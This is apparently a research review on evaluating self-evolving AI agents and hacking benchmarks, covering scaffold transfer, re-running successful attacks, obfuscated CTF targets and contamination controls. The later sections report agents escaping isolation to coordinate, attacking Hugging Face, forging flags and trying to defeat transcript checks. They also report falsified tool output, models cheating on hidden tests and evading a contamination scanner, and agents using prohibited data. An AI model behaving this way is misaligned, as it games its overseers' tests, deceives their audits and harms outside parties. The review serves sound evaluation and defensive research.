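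Which model wrote the updates made little difference. On each benchmark, the average gain from the best writer's updates was at most 3.1 points higher than that from the worst writer's. On SkillsBench, updates by Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest model, produced a gain of 3.8 points, compared with 2.3 for Claude Opus 4.6. On one data-processing task, the two models wrote essentially the same procedure, including a filter that the solver had left out.

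The solver mattered far more. In software repair, Qwen3-235B gained 19.3 points from a starting score of 20.7%. Opus 4.6 gained only 2.6 points, probably because it already solved 74% of the tasks. The weak Qwen3-32B had the most room to improve but gained only 4.4 points. On SkillsBench, it opened a saved skill in 25% of its runs, compared with 96% for Opus, and followed the instructions in 14% of the runs where it opened one. These gains are somewhat inflated, since each is the best of three results with different writers, but that can't explain the gap between 19.3 points and 2.6.

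Lin and colleagues scored each task before using its transcript to revise the scaffold. The improvement for Qwen3-235B therefore came from revisions based on other tasks. This is better evidence of transfer than a rerun of the training tasks would be, though all the tasks came from the same benchmark.

EvoHunt only partly fits this account, because its smaller Qwen models gained more from the GLM playbook than from the GPT one. Which model writes the updates may matter more in security auditing, though the difference in software could instead explain that result.

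### Self-Harness and other evidence of transfer

*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger gains on tasks outside the training set. In this system, the model groups its failures by cause, proposes small edits to its own scaffold and tests each one. All nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks improved on both training and held-out tasks. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, MiniMax M2.5's held-out score rose from 40.5% to 61.9%.

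However, the system used those held-out tasks to choose its edits. It accepted an edit only if the edit raised the score on at least one of the two sets without lowering it on the other. The model never saw the transcripts from the held-out set, so it couldn't copy solutions from them, but a lucky score on that set could get an edit accepted. The rule also made it very unlikely that the final scaffold would have a lower held-out score, so nine improvements out of nine are weaker evidence than they seem.

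The rise from 40.5% to 61.9% is an increase from 17 to 26 successes in 42 attempts, two at each of 21 tasks. If the attempts are independent, the increase is about twice the standard deviation of the difference between two such scores, before allowing for selection. MiniMax gained only seven points on the training tasks whose failures had prompted the edits. Its gain on the 21 other tasks was three times as large, which suggests that luck contributed.

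Selection can't explain all of the results. On AppWorld, GLM-5 went from 74 to 140 successes in 180 held-out attempts. Some of this gain may come from learning the benchmark's conventions, because the accepted edits included rules for how to finish a task. Kim and colleagues found that AppWorld's original scoring could fail an agent that had done everything asked but also submitted an unrequested answer. Correcting that rule moved GPT-OSS-120B from below GPT-OSS-20B to above it. In software repair, GLM-5 gained only one held-out success, going from 32 to 33 in 66 attempts.

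*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) used a stricter split, with held-out tasks that the loop never ran. The seed was a 49-line program with one tool, and the loop trained on 60 tasks from each of five benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 gained about five points on the held-out tasks, with intervals that exclude zero. Three separate runs with Sol ended within a point of each other. GLM-5.3-Flash gained about two points, which could be chance, and GPT-5.6 Luna finished below its seed.

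Sol's new scaffold gained an average of 12.5 points on five benchmarks that the loop had not used. Nearly all of the gain came from BrowseComp-Plus, a test of finding obscure facts, and the other four scores barely changed.

Other systems show similarly uneven transfer. *MemoHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average gain of 9.8 points when a learned scaffold was moved to other models, but improvement on only some of the new test suites. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) reports nearly perfect scores on unseen tasks from two sets of simple puzzles, but these are best test scores and may involve some selection. The same method achieved nothing on NetHack, a much harder game.

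### Why the studies disagree

A weak starting point explains much of the disagreement. Xu's evolved scaffolds for Sol and GLM-5.3 performed about as well as Codex and Claude Code, which engineers had built for everyday use. A developer who started with either of those would already have most of the five points. The additions included shortening long outputs, compressing the history and checking work before finishing, which are all common in good scaffolds.

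But Wang's team also started with a single command-line tool and found no transfer. Their models averaged 68% with that starting scaffold, while those in *Self-Harness* scored between 18% and 46% on a similar set of tasks. A weaker model may fail without a reminder to create the required output file, which a more capable model can do unprompted. Lin's results support this explanation, as long as the weaker model can follow the reminder.

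Wang and colleagues suggest that Terminal-Bench scores may not depend much on the scaffold. Yet *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey that analysed public leaderboard entries for Terminal-Bench 2.0, found large differences between scaffolds running the same model. The leaderboard doesn't show how much of that comes from tuning to the benchmark, but a good scaffold does seem able to raise scores. Xu's three improving models also gained most on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the version on which Wang's held-out result was flat. With 34 test tasks in one study and 29 in the other, chance could account for some of the difference.

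Budget matters mainly for gains on the practice tasks, which *Self-Harness* does not compare with plain retries. Neither scaffold has practised on the held-out tasks, so it is fair to compare one attempt by each. The lack of a retry comparison is therefore a weaker objection to Xu's held-out gains than to claims about the practice tasks.

The evidence supports modest transfer when a loop adds basic features that a scaffold lacks. The evidence that a loop can improve a scaffold experts have already tuned is much weaker. Xu's results and those in *Self-Harness* don't establish that the optimised agent can solve tasks the seed agent could not, because neither study shows how many of the newly solved tasks the seed agent would have solved with more attempts.

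### What carries over to hacking tests

Some of these lessons apply to cyber evaluations too because they concern measurement. In any field, a higher pass@1 doesn't imply wider coverage, and tasks used to choose a scaffold can't also give an unbiased final score. A hacking scaffold could also have a faulty rule like the classification scaffold's, such as one that applies a single competition's flag format everywhere.

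It is harder to predict whether evolution would expand the set of targets an agent can break into. In hacking, as in the games and the *Blow Out* question, each action determines what the agent sees next. A better search or a new tool could therefore reveal a weakness that no number of retries with the old scaffold would find. But a CTF verifier reports only success or failure, while the games report progress throughout. A range with many separate steps would give an evolution loop more feedback.

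Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B, open-weight models that an attacker can download, gained the most in Lin's software-repair test. If hacking tasks follow the same pattern, a risk assessment that tests an evolved scaffold only on the strongest model could underestimate how much it helps a weaker one.

Existing security results are only suggestive. On new projects, three runs of Shuttle's original workflow together found about half the share of bugs that the evolved workflow found on average. This suggests that evolution does more than reduce the number of retries needed, but three runs are too few to tell what the original would find in 64.

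A direct test would be to freeze an evolved scaffold, run it and a well-engineered seed 64 times each on every held-out target, and list the targets gained and lost at each level of difficulty. With 39 tasks, as in the version of Cybench that *Beyond Success Rate* uses, that would take 4,992 runs. At that paper's usual limit of $2.10 per run, this would cost at most about $10,500 per model, plus the cost of evolving the scaffold. But the tasks would have to be harder than Cybench, because GPT-5.5 already solves more than 90% of it, which leaves few new tasks to gain.

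## Repeating a success on the same, altered and later targets

*CyberEvolver* (2026) describes a system that rewrites a hacking agent's scaffold after failed attempts on a target and stops as soon as one version succeeds. In one test, with up to 16 attempts per task, it solved 15 of 40 tasks based on real vulnerabilities, while the unchanged seed agent solved eight with the same limit. But each successful version had run only once, so the count doesn't show whether it would succeed again or work on other targets.

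An evaluator can find out with three increasingly demanding tests:

| Test | What the evaluator changes | What a pass shows | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen re-run | The flag, passwords and keys, on a fresh copy of the target | The saved agent can repeat this attack | The first success was lucky or relied on a copied secret |
| Altered target | The code around the weakness, but not the attack it needs | The agent doesn't depend on the details of one version | The agent's notes fit only the original version |
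| Later targets | The whole target, for unrelated ones that appeared later | The agent learned something that works elsewhere | The gain is limited to the practice targets, or the new ones are harder |

The seed agent has to take the same tests, because a pass is evidence of improvement only if the seed agent does worse.

### Running the winning version again

For a frozen re-run, the evaluator saves the scaffold as it was at the start of the successful attempt, disables further changes and runs it several times. The evaluator needs that exact version because a self-evolving agent may change from one run to the next, as the survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) points out.

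The secrets need changing because the scaffold may contain the old ones. *CyberEvolver* summarises each failed attempt but keeps credentials and memory addresses word for word, and the model that edits the scaffold reads those summaries. A password from the third attempt could end up in the instructions for the fourth. If the saved agent succeeds with the old secrets but fails with new ones, it probably relied on a copied value.

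If it fails with both, the first success was probably lucky. An agent that succeeds in 5% of attempts has a 56% chance of at least one success in 16. The search may still be effective, since 16 different scaffolds will usually try more approaches than one scaffold run 16 times. To test the search, the evaluator would have to repeat all of it from the seed agent. An attacker who can reset the target could also repeat the search, so a failed frozen re-run doesn't mean the target is safe.

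Frozen re-runs of this kind seem to be rare in security research. EvoHunt and *MetaVul* froze their agents but tested them on new code. Shuttle comes closer because it ran each version of its workflow three times on the same training projects, but it audits code rather than attacking a running target.

In a larger experiment outside security, described in *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used four evolution methods to improve two scaffolds on two benchmarks, one of banking tasks and one of command-line tasks. They froze the 16 resulting agents and ran each one, along with its seed, eight times on every task. The average success rate rose for 11 of the 16 agents, and the number of tasks solved at least once rose for ten.

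All 16 agents solved some tasks that their seeds had never solved and failed some that their seeds had solved. This is weaker evidence of change than it sounds, because an unchanged agent would also seem to gain and lose tasks. An agent that solves a task 5% of the time has a 45% chance of solving it in only one of two sets of eight runs.

The success rate of one agent, evolved with a method called HyperAgents, rose by 5.2 points across the 97 banking tasks. The gain was about seven points on the 50 tasks it had practised on, eight on the 20 used to select versions, and roughly zero on the 27 held back for the final test. The gain persisted when the agent was frozen and the tasks were repeated, but it didn't extend to new tasks from the same benchmark, although 27 tasks are too few to rule out a gain of several points. Ten of the 16 agents did better than their seeds on the held-back tasks.

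### Changing the code but keeping the weakness

An altered target looks different from the original but needs the same attack. Making such targets by hand is slow, and a careless edit can remove the weakness that the attack exploits. Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026), in *Capture the Flags*, automated the work with Evolve-CTF, which, despite its name, alters the challenges and not the agents.

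Evolve-CTF takes a CTF challenge written in Python and rewrites the source code without changing what the program does. It can rename every variable, function and class, or add comments and unused functions. It can also add loops that never run because their conditions are always false, with the conditions made complicated enough that this isn't obvious. The harshest change uses a separate program, PyObfuscator, to encrypt the text inside the code and compress the result. The tool then checks each new version against the challenge's reference solution to confirm that the original attack still works.

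An evaluator can combine the changes. Each challenge has 2 × 6 × 2 = 24 versions, including the original, because the evaluator can rename or not, add one of five kinds of insertion or none, and obfuscate or not. The researchers made these families from 16 challenges, two from Cybench and 14 from InterCode CTF, which they chose because earlier models could already solve them. They tested nine models from 2025, four of them at two levels of reasoning effort, making 13 configurations. They ran each configuration five times on every version, with up to 200,000 tokens per run.

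| Change to the code | Runs that captured the flag |
|---|---|
| None | 98.0% |
| New names | 97.3% |
| Added comments | 97.0% |
| Added conditionals | 95.1% |
| Added functions | 94.3% |
| Added loops | 88.5% |
| All four additions together | 64.0% |
| New names and all four additions | 55.7% |
| Obfuscation alone | 28.4% |
| Obfuscation with other changes | 22.9–28.8% |

The agents coped well with any single change except obfuscation. Combining four kinds of addition lowered the success rate much further, even though the tool limits the number of additions so that the code is about as long as with one kind. Extra reasoning effort made little difference.

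Three of the 16 challenges inflate the success rate on obfuscated code because they require little more than running a supplied program. The agents nearly always solved these three, however much the code had changed. Assuming they always did, their success rate on the other 13 was about 12% when obfuscation was the only change.

In 97.9% of the failures, the agent ran out of tokens, and only 1.1% ended with three wrong flags, so most failures don't show that the agents had misunderstood the challenge. One DeepSeek run decompressed an obfuscated program and solved the challenge fairly easily. In another run on the same program, a syntax error in the agent's own decompression script led it to try several approaches that failed, and it fixed the script too late to finish. AISI now allows up to 250 times as many tokens on its CTF tasks, so the low scores may reflect the token budget more than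 what the agents could eventually do.

These results help an evaluator choose how to alter targets when testing an evolved agent. Renaming lowered ordinary agents' scores by less than one point, so it adds almost no difficulty. If an evolved agent did much worse after renaming, it would probably be because its notes referred to the old names. Obfuscation is less useful for detecting this because agents without notes also fail.

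The evaluator also needs to change the flag, since a program that behaves as before still reveals the same one. A repaired copy of the target is a good additional control. An agent that still captures the flag there must have found another way to it, possibly through the test setup. *MetaVul* similarly pairs each vulnerable function with its fixed version, and an agent scores only if it identifies the first as vulnerable and the second as not vulnerable.

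### Targets that appeared later

The final test in *MetaVul* used 430 pairs of functions that were never used in the optimisation loop. With Claude Opus 4.6, the best scaffold gained 23.3 points on the pairs used for optimisation and 8.4 on the new ones. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, the gains were 21.8 and 25.8. The scaffolds therefore also helped with code that was not used to optimise them, but the bugs in the final test date from 2008 to 2022, so the models may have seen them in training.

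A recent test date, like EvoHunt's, only partly solves this problem. *MobileCybench* (2026) lists three things to check before calling a discovery new: the model's training cutoff, the agent's web access during the run, and the exact version of the software tested. In one of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol built a working exploit, but the flaw had been public for more than two years before the model's training cutoff.

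In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) tested models on real thefts that happened after all of the models had been released. EVMBench is a smart-contract security benchmark from OpenAI, the investment firm Paradigm and the security firm OtterSec. It contains 120 vulnerabilities from past audit contests. In the original study, the best agents detected 45.6% of them and exploited 72.2% of a smaller, selected set.

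Peng's team first repeated the tests on the original tasks in March 2026, with 26 agent configurations instead of 14. The best detection score was similar, at 47.5%. On exploitation, GPT-5.3-Codex had led with 72.2% but now scored at most 49.7%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 led with 61.1%. Most configurations ran only once, so variation between runs may explain part of the drop. The researchers also reached the models through an intermediary, OpenRouter, and couldn't rule out that it served slightly different versions.

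The researchers then tested eight configurations on detecting the flaws behind 22 later incidents. They report large changes in rank, but the first ranking had 26 entries and the second had eight. GLM-5, for example, moved from 25th to 7th but was second to last in both. When only those eight configurations are ranked on both tests, using GPT-5.3-Codex's scores from OpenAI's own scaffold, six move by at most one place. The main exception is Gemini 3.1 Pro with custom tools, which fell from second place to last place. It found 6 of 20 flaws (95% interval 15–52%), and that interval includes its earlier score of 37.5%.

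Five agents each tried to exploit all 22 incidents, and none carried out a complete, profitable attack on any of them. But the best agent at detection, Claude Opus 4.6, had found 13 of the 20 flaws it was graded on (65%).

It is tempting to conclude that the agents could exploit only what they had seen in training, but the new tasks differed from the old ones in other ways too:

- The agents worked on a copy of a live blockchain from just before the real attack, so they had to deal with all the other contracts that the target relied on.
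- They had to obtain the tokens needed for the attack themselves, and they received no hints.
- An attack counted only if it made a net profit, whereas the original tasks gave partial credit for taking some of the money.
- Each attempt had a six-hour limit.

Peng and colleagues accept that the stricter conditions explain part of the gap. Their detection results are also evidence against novelty as the main cause. If the agents had been relying on remembered audit reports, they should have found a smaller share of the new flaws than of the older ones, but seven of the eight found a larger share. The new flaws may have been easier to spot, since all or nearly all of the agents found six of the 22.

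Detection also requires less than exploitation. An agent gets credit if the flaw appears anywhere in its report, with no penalty for false alarms, while an attacker has to decide which suspicion to pursue. Telling the agents where the flaw was would help show whether they had trouble finding it or exploiting it. In the original EVMBench study, detailed hints raised GPT-5.2's exploitation score from 62.5% to 95.8%. An evaluator could isolate the effect of novelty by testing the agents on older incidents under the same strict conditions.

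Zero successes in 110 agent-incident pairs is also limited evidence, because the five agents faced the same 22 incidents and probably found the same ones hard. If the pairs were independent, the upper limit of the 95% interval for the success rate would be about 3%. Counting only the 22 incidents raises it to about 15%.

None of the agents in these two studies rewrote themselves between attempts, so the scores don't show whether evolved agents would do better or worse. Evolve-CTF and the later incidents are still useful for testing evolved agents.

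### How 15 out of 40 can mean different things

The following numbers are invented. A seed agent gets 16 attempts at each of 40 targets and solves nine. A self-evolution loop with the same number of attempts solves 15, including those nine. A paper would report a rise from 22.5% to 37.5%.

The evaluator saves the winning scaffold for each of the six extra targets. Each scaffold then gets ten frozen re-runs on a fresh copy with new secrets, and ten runs on an altered version with new names and added code. The seed agent gets the same runs and fails them all. The table shows two possible sets of results, as successes out of ten:

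| Target | Set 1: frozen re-run | Set 1: altered target | Set 2: frozen re-run | Set 2: altered target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 10 | 1 |
| C | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 7 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 8 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

From the first set of results, the evaluator can say that evolution produced working attacks on five targets that the seed agent rarely or never solves. Those attacks don't depend on the names or layout of one version of a target. The success on target F was probably luck.

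In the second set, only the successes on A and B are repeatable, and those two scaffolds almost always fail once the code changes. They probably contain steps that work on only one version of the software, which would still be valuable to an attacker if many victims run that version. The other four scaffolds rarely succeed even on the original code, so the evaluator can conclude only that the search broke into each of those targets once.

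Ten runs are enough to tell these cases apart, since the 95% interval for the success rate is 60–98% after nine successes and 0–28% after none. Ten runs are too few, though, to show that the scaffold for target A is more reliable than the one for target D. The checks take 240 runs, including the seed agent's, while the original comparison may have used up to 1,280.

Neither set shows how the scaffolds would do on later, unrelated targets, where even the five reliable ones from the first set might do worse than the seed scaffold. *CyberEvolver* includes a comparison with ACE, a method that builds one shared playbook for many targets. Agents with the shared playbook scored below the plain seed agent in nine of 16 combinations of model and benchmark when both had four attempts per target.

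## When agents learn the test or share what they find

A frozen re-run shows whether a success was repeatable or lucky if the runs are separate and the agent can succeed only by attacking the target. Some of the largest tests of 2026 met neither condition.

### 1,200 agents that were meant to work alone

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym with tens of thousands of agents, each in its own isolated environment. Each task names one vulnerability in real software, which the agent has to exploit to retrieve a flag. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to contact each other and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. METR is an independent group that tests AI models, and its investigators spent six days at OpenAI reading the records. About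 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

The investigators judged that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how ExploitGym's scorer worked, and less to steal answers. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be exploited through the named vulnerability, a flaw they did not intend. An agent given one of these targets can pass only by deceiving the scorer. Most of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had such a target, which gave them a reason to learn how the scorer worked.

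Within hours, the group could produce valid flags without attacking the targets. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, puts the time at four hours. But the agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way, so they spent days trying to defeat that check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented such a check, and the forged flags would have passed.

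A verifier that only compares strings would therefore have recorded successes on both possible and impossible tasks. If 30–40% of the tasks are impossible, an honest agent can score at most 60–70%, and a higher score is a sign of cheating. Impossible tasks can also serve as a control, like a repaired copy of a target, if the evaluator knows which tasks are impossible.

Contact between agents could also have lowered the score. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs but would give the group information about the scorer. Others crashed their environments while testing shared tools. At least some of these agents might have solved their tasks working alone.

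### How 1,200 runs can count as 20

The pass@k formula assumes independent attempts, and so do the usual intervals around an average score. Agents that share findings tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose every pair of runs has the same correlation ρ, and each outcome has variance σ². The average of n runs then has variance

(σ²/n) · (1 + (n−1)ρ)

compared with σ²/n for independent runs. The n correlated runs are therefore worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones, called the effective sample size:

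n_eff = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

For 1,200 runs and an assumed correlation of 0.05, the denominator is 1 + 1,199 × 0.05 = 60.95, so the effective sample size is about 20. The table shows how other correlations would change the 95% margin around a score of 50%.

| Assumed correlation | Effective sample size | Margin around a score of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 | ±3 points |
| 0.001 | 546 | ±4 points |
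| 0.01 | 92 | ±10 points |
| 0.05 | 20 | ±22 points |

More agents would hardly help, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between runs. If ρ is 0.05, even 100,000 runs are equivalent to fewer than 20 independent ones.

These correlations are assumed, not measured from the July runs. METR reports that more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been in contact for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined it. That is strong evidence that the agents influenced each other's choice of what to work on, but it doesn't show whether they passed their tasks. The correlation also can't have been equal for every pair, since some agents with identical tasks formed teams, while most of the tens of thousands of agents never joined the main group.

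The formula also corrects only the margin of error, but sharing can change the average score too. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 0.1% chance of discovering a trick that passes every task, and none can pass without it. If they work alone, about one succeeds, and the score is 0.1%. If they share discoveries immediately, there is a 70% chance that at least one finds the trick and all 1,200 succeed, and a 30% chance that none do. The expected score rises from 0.1% to 70%, although no agent has become more skilled. Because all the agents now have the same outcome, the correlation is 1 and the effective sample size is one.

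Dropping the agents known to have been in contact would not correct the score. Those agents disproportionately had impossible tasks, so the remaining sample would be easier than the original and the score would be too high. Agents also communicated through other channels, although METR thinks these carried only a small share of the traffic.

The messages worked like the notes in a self-evolution loop, though nobody had planned one. They remained after the agent that wrote them stopped, and agents launched two or three days later could read them. Such sharing could also spoil a comparison between an evolved agent and its seed. If both run at the same time on infrastructure that lets them exchange information, the seed can pick up what the evolved agent has learned, making the measured gain too small.

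### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026, before GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the July runs, METR (2026) tested it on software tasks with one agent working at a time. METR tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. The result depended mostly on how the evaluators scored cheating.

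METR defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one case, the model used its intermediate submissions to get information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

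| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest figure is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time work, so the scoring rule alone can move the model from behind its competitors to far ahead of them.

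METR considers none of the three figures robust. The highest is well beyond the range in which METR's tasks give reliable measurements. The upper end of the middle figure's interval is almost 900 times the lower end, because discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative. The lowest figure comes from METR's standard method and has the narrower of the two intervals METR gives, but it depends on which attempts METR detected and on the assumption that the model would have failed all of those tasks if it had attempted them honestly.

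Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks, solves four honestly, fails three and cheats on three. Its score is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluator discards those three tasks and 70% if cheating counts as success. Without cheating, the agent would have solved between 40% and 70% of the tasks. The 57% score is accurate only if it would have solved the discarded tasks about as often as the others. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, as happened in ExploitGym, 57% is too high because the discarded tasks are mostly ones it would have failed. Undetected cheating counts as success under all three rules, so even the lowest score can be too high.

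METR believes the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can also influence how often a model cheats, and a self-evolving agent may rewrite its own prompts. An agent that keeps any change that raises its score could keep a habit of probing the test software as readily as a better method. A before-and-after comparison should therefore report the cheating rate for both versions of the agent.

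METR judged the model's overall capability from other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. These suggested that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

### Keeping answers out of an evolved scaffold

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is a test of self-evolution designed with these problems in mind. It covers web research, office work and general agent tasks, but not hacking. One model, the evolver, rewrites the scaffold of a second model, which solves the tasks and never changes. The evolver has up to 20 rounds to improve the scaffold on 160 validation tasks, and the final score comes from 448 held-out tasks.

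The evolver can see the validation answers because it needs them to work out why an attempt failed. To limit what it can pass on, it can write only to the scaffold and to a scratch area that the solving model can't read. The solving model gets a read-only copy of the scaffold, a fresh workspace, and the task with the answers and scoring fields removed. Neither model can access the final tasks until the scaffold is frozen.

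Separation can't stop the solving model from finding the answers to the final tasks online, and the research tasks require web access. Huang's team therefore scans everything that web and shell tools return for signs of benchmark datasets and answer keys. An attempt scores zero if protected material reaches the model, but there is no penalty for a search that finds nothing or that the software blocks in time. This rule makes sense for a capability score because a failed search can't have helped the model, although someone studying the model's honesty would also want to count failed searches.

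The scan detects only known patterns, so an auditing agent also reads the complete transcripts of both models. It caught one of the nine evolvers, MiniMax M3, evading the scanner. The researchers scored the affected attempts as zero, which put MiniMax M3 at 41.4, just behind Qwen3.7-Max at 41.5. Zeroing one research task lowers the overall score by roughly 0.16 points, so one or two attempts can change a model's rank.

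Transcript audits have their own weaknesses. METR also used AI agents to read the July transcripts, because there were about 1,300 of them and many ran to millions of tokens. The auditing agents made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some of the recorded tool output. The cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but an audit that relies on the transcript would miss a more careful falsification. Records kept outside the agent's reach would be safer evidence.

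### Removing the contaminated part

Setting one attempt's score to zero is enough if the leaked answer affected only that attempt, but an answer that has entered the agent's weights or saved notes can affect every later attempt. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had to deal with this problem in *CoEvoBench* because the benchmark lets an AI system, called the researcher, retrain a small model as well as rewrite its scaffold. The researcher has 24 hours to improve both before the final test. Like *Evo-Bench*, *CoEvoBench* doesn't include hacking tasks.

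After each run, an auditing agent makes six fixed checks of the training data, the files opened, the network logs and other evidence. People then review what it flags. In the main experiment, they confirmed violations in 22 of 75 runs. The agent being tested had accessed prohibited data in all 22, and had also trained on it in six. Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 each had seven runs with violations, Qwen3.8-max had six, Claude Opus 5 had two and GPT-6 Astra had none.

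For these runs, Xiao's team replaced the trained weights with the original ones, kept the new scaffold, and tested the pair again. The team kept the scaffolds because a search of the final versions found no embedded test content or code written for particular tasks. But a researcher that has seen prohibited material can also use it to choose between two general-looking scaffolds, and a code search wouldn't reveal that. The paper therefore includes a stricter calculation that uses the original system, including its scaffold, for all 22 runs.

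| Researcher | Violations in 15 runs | Score with original weights and new scaffold | Score with original weights and scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 7.9 | 5.5 |
| Qwen3.8-max | 6 | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 7 | 12.2 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2 | 24.2 | 21.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 31.2 | 31.2 |

The last two columns differ only in how they treat runs with violations. Both rank the researchers in the same order, but the stricter rule removes about a third of GLM-5.3's score, so the choice of column affects how much GLM-5.3 appears to have improved its agent.

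The main rule is also a weak deterrent. In runs without violations, Qwen3.8-max's training added only 1.1 points on average, so losing the trained weights would typically lower the score only slightly. However, 16 of the 22 runs lost their weights without having trained on prohibited data. The rule makes more sense as a way to get a usable score from a contaminated run than as a punishment.

An evaluator could do something similar with a hacking agent that carries notes between attempts. If an audit of the notes turns up a leaked answer or a way around the scorer, the evaluator can delete that passage and run the agent again. If the passage was mixed in with other advice, restarting from the seed agent would be safer.

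### Public information looked up during a run

An agent with web access may find a published description of the flaw it is supposed to discover. *Evo-Bench* would treat using a benchmark's answer key as a violation, but using a security notice is harder to classify, since real attackers read them too. Looking up the flaw is part of the job if the test is about breaking into software that its owner hasn't updated, but a success that depends on the lookup should not count if the test is about discovering new flaws.

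*MobileCybench* can identify which flaw an agent used. It tests agents on 13 Android apps, using hidden checks called probes. Each probe checks something the app must guarantee, such as that one user can't read another's files. The evaluator runs the agent's attack on a clean copy of the app, and the agent scores if any guarantee fails. The probes don't show whether the flaw was new or one the agent had read about. But the evaluator can then replay the attack on versions of the app with and without the fix for a particular flaw. If the attack works only on the version without the fix, it used that flaw, and the evaluator can check whether the first public notice of the flaw came before the run.

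Nobody had reported 23 of the benchmark's 24 reference flaws before the project. An agent can't look up an unreported flaw, but six of the 23 now have public entries in the standard vulnerability catalogue, so anyone running the benchmark later will need to check the agent's web requests. Blocking access would be simpler but would make the test less like a real attack.

### Unplanned routes as a hacking skill

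There is a good case for giving the agents credit, because hackers also look for routes that the designer overlooked. A benchmark that gives credit only for the expected route can underestimate a dangerous agent. By this argument, the July agents showed more offensive skill outside their assigned tasks than inside them. They entered a real company's servers, which is stronger evidence of what such agents can do to an outside organisation than another flag from a practice target.

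*MobileCybench* fits part of this argument by design, because its probes credit any route that breaks a guarantee, including one that uses flaws its creators didn't know about. One agent found an unreported flaw in Home Assistant, an app that can unlock a front door when the owner's phone arrives home. A verifier built around a list of known flaws would have missed it.

The probes count an unplanned route through the target as a success, but not a forged result. They read protected records in the app or its server and ignore anything the agent could have written itself, such as a message claiming success. As a control, the researchers replayed a do-nothing attack in all 25 combinations of app and attack setting, and no probe was triggered.

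Forging an ExploitGym flag takes skill, but it is little evidence that the agent can exploit the vulnerability named in the task. On the impossible tasks, a pass can't reflect that ability at all. The July agents also worked as a group. METR thinks that even very long-lived agents of similar ability would probably not have reached some of the same milestones alone, so the attack is better evidence of what hundreds of cooperating agents can do than of what one can do.

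An evaluator can keep both kinds of evidence by reporting them separately. The benchmark score would include only attempts that met the conditions of the task, and ideally the evaluator would repeat the others after closing the gap. A separate account would describe each unplanned route, how many agents found it on their own, and how many learned of it from others. If one agent discovers a way to forge flags and 19 others copy it, the account would list one discovery and 19 reuses. Even without copying, the number of successful runs can overstate how many different flaws the agents used. The 124 successful runs in *MobileCybench* used only 19 of the reference flaws, and three of those flaws accounted for 57 of the runs.
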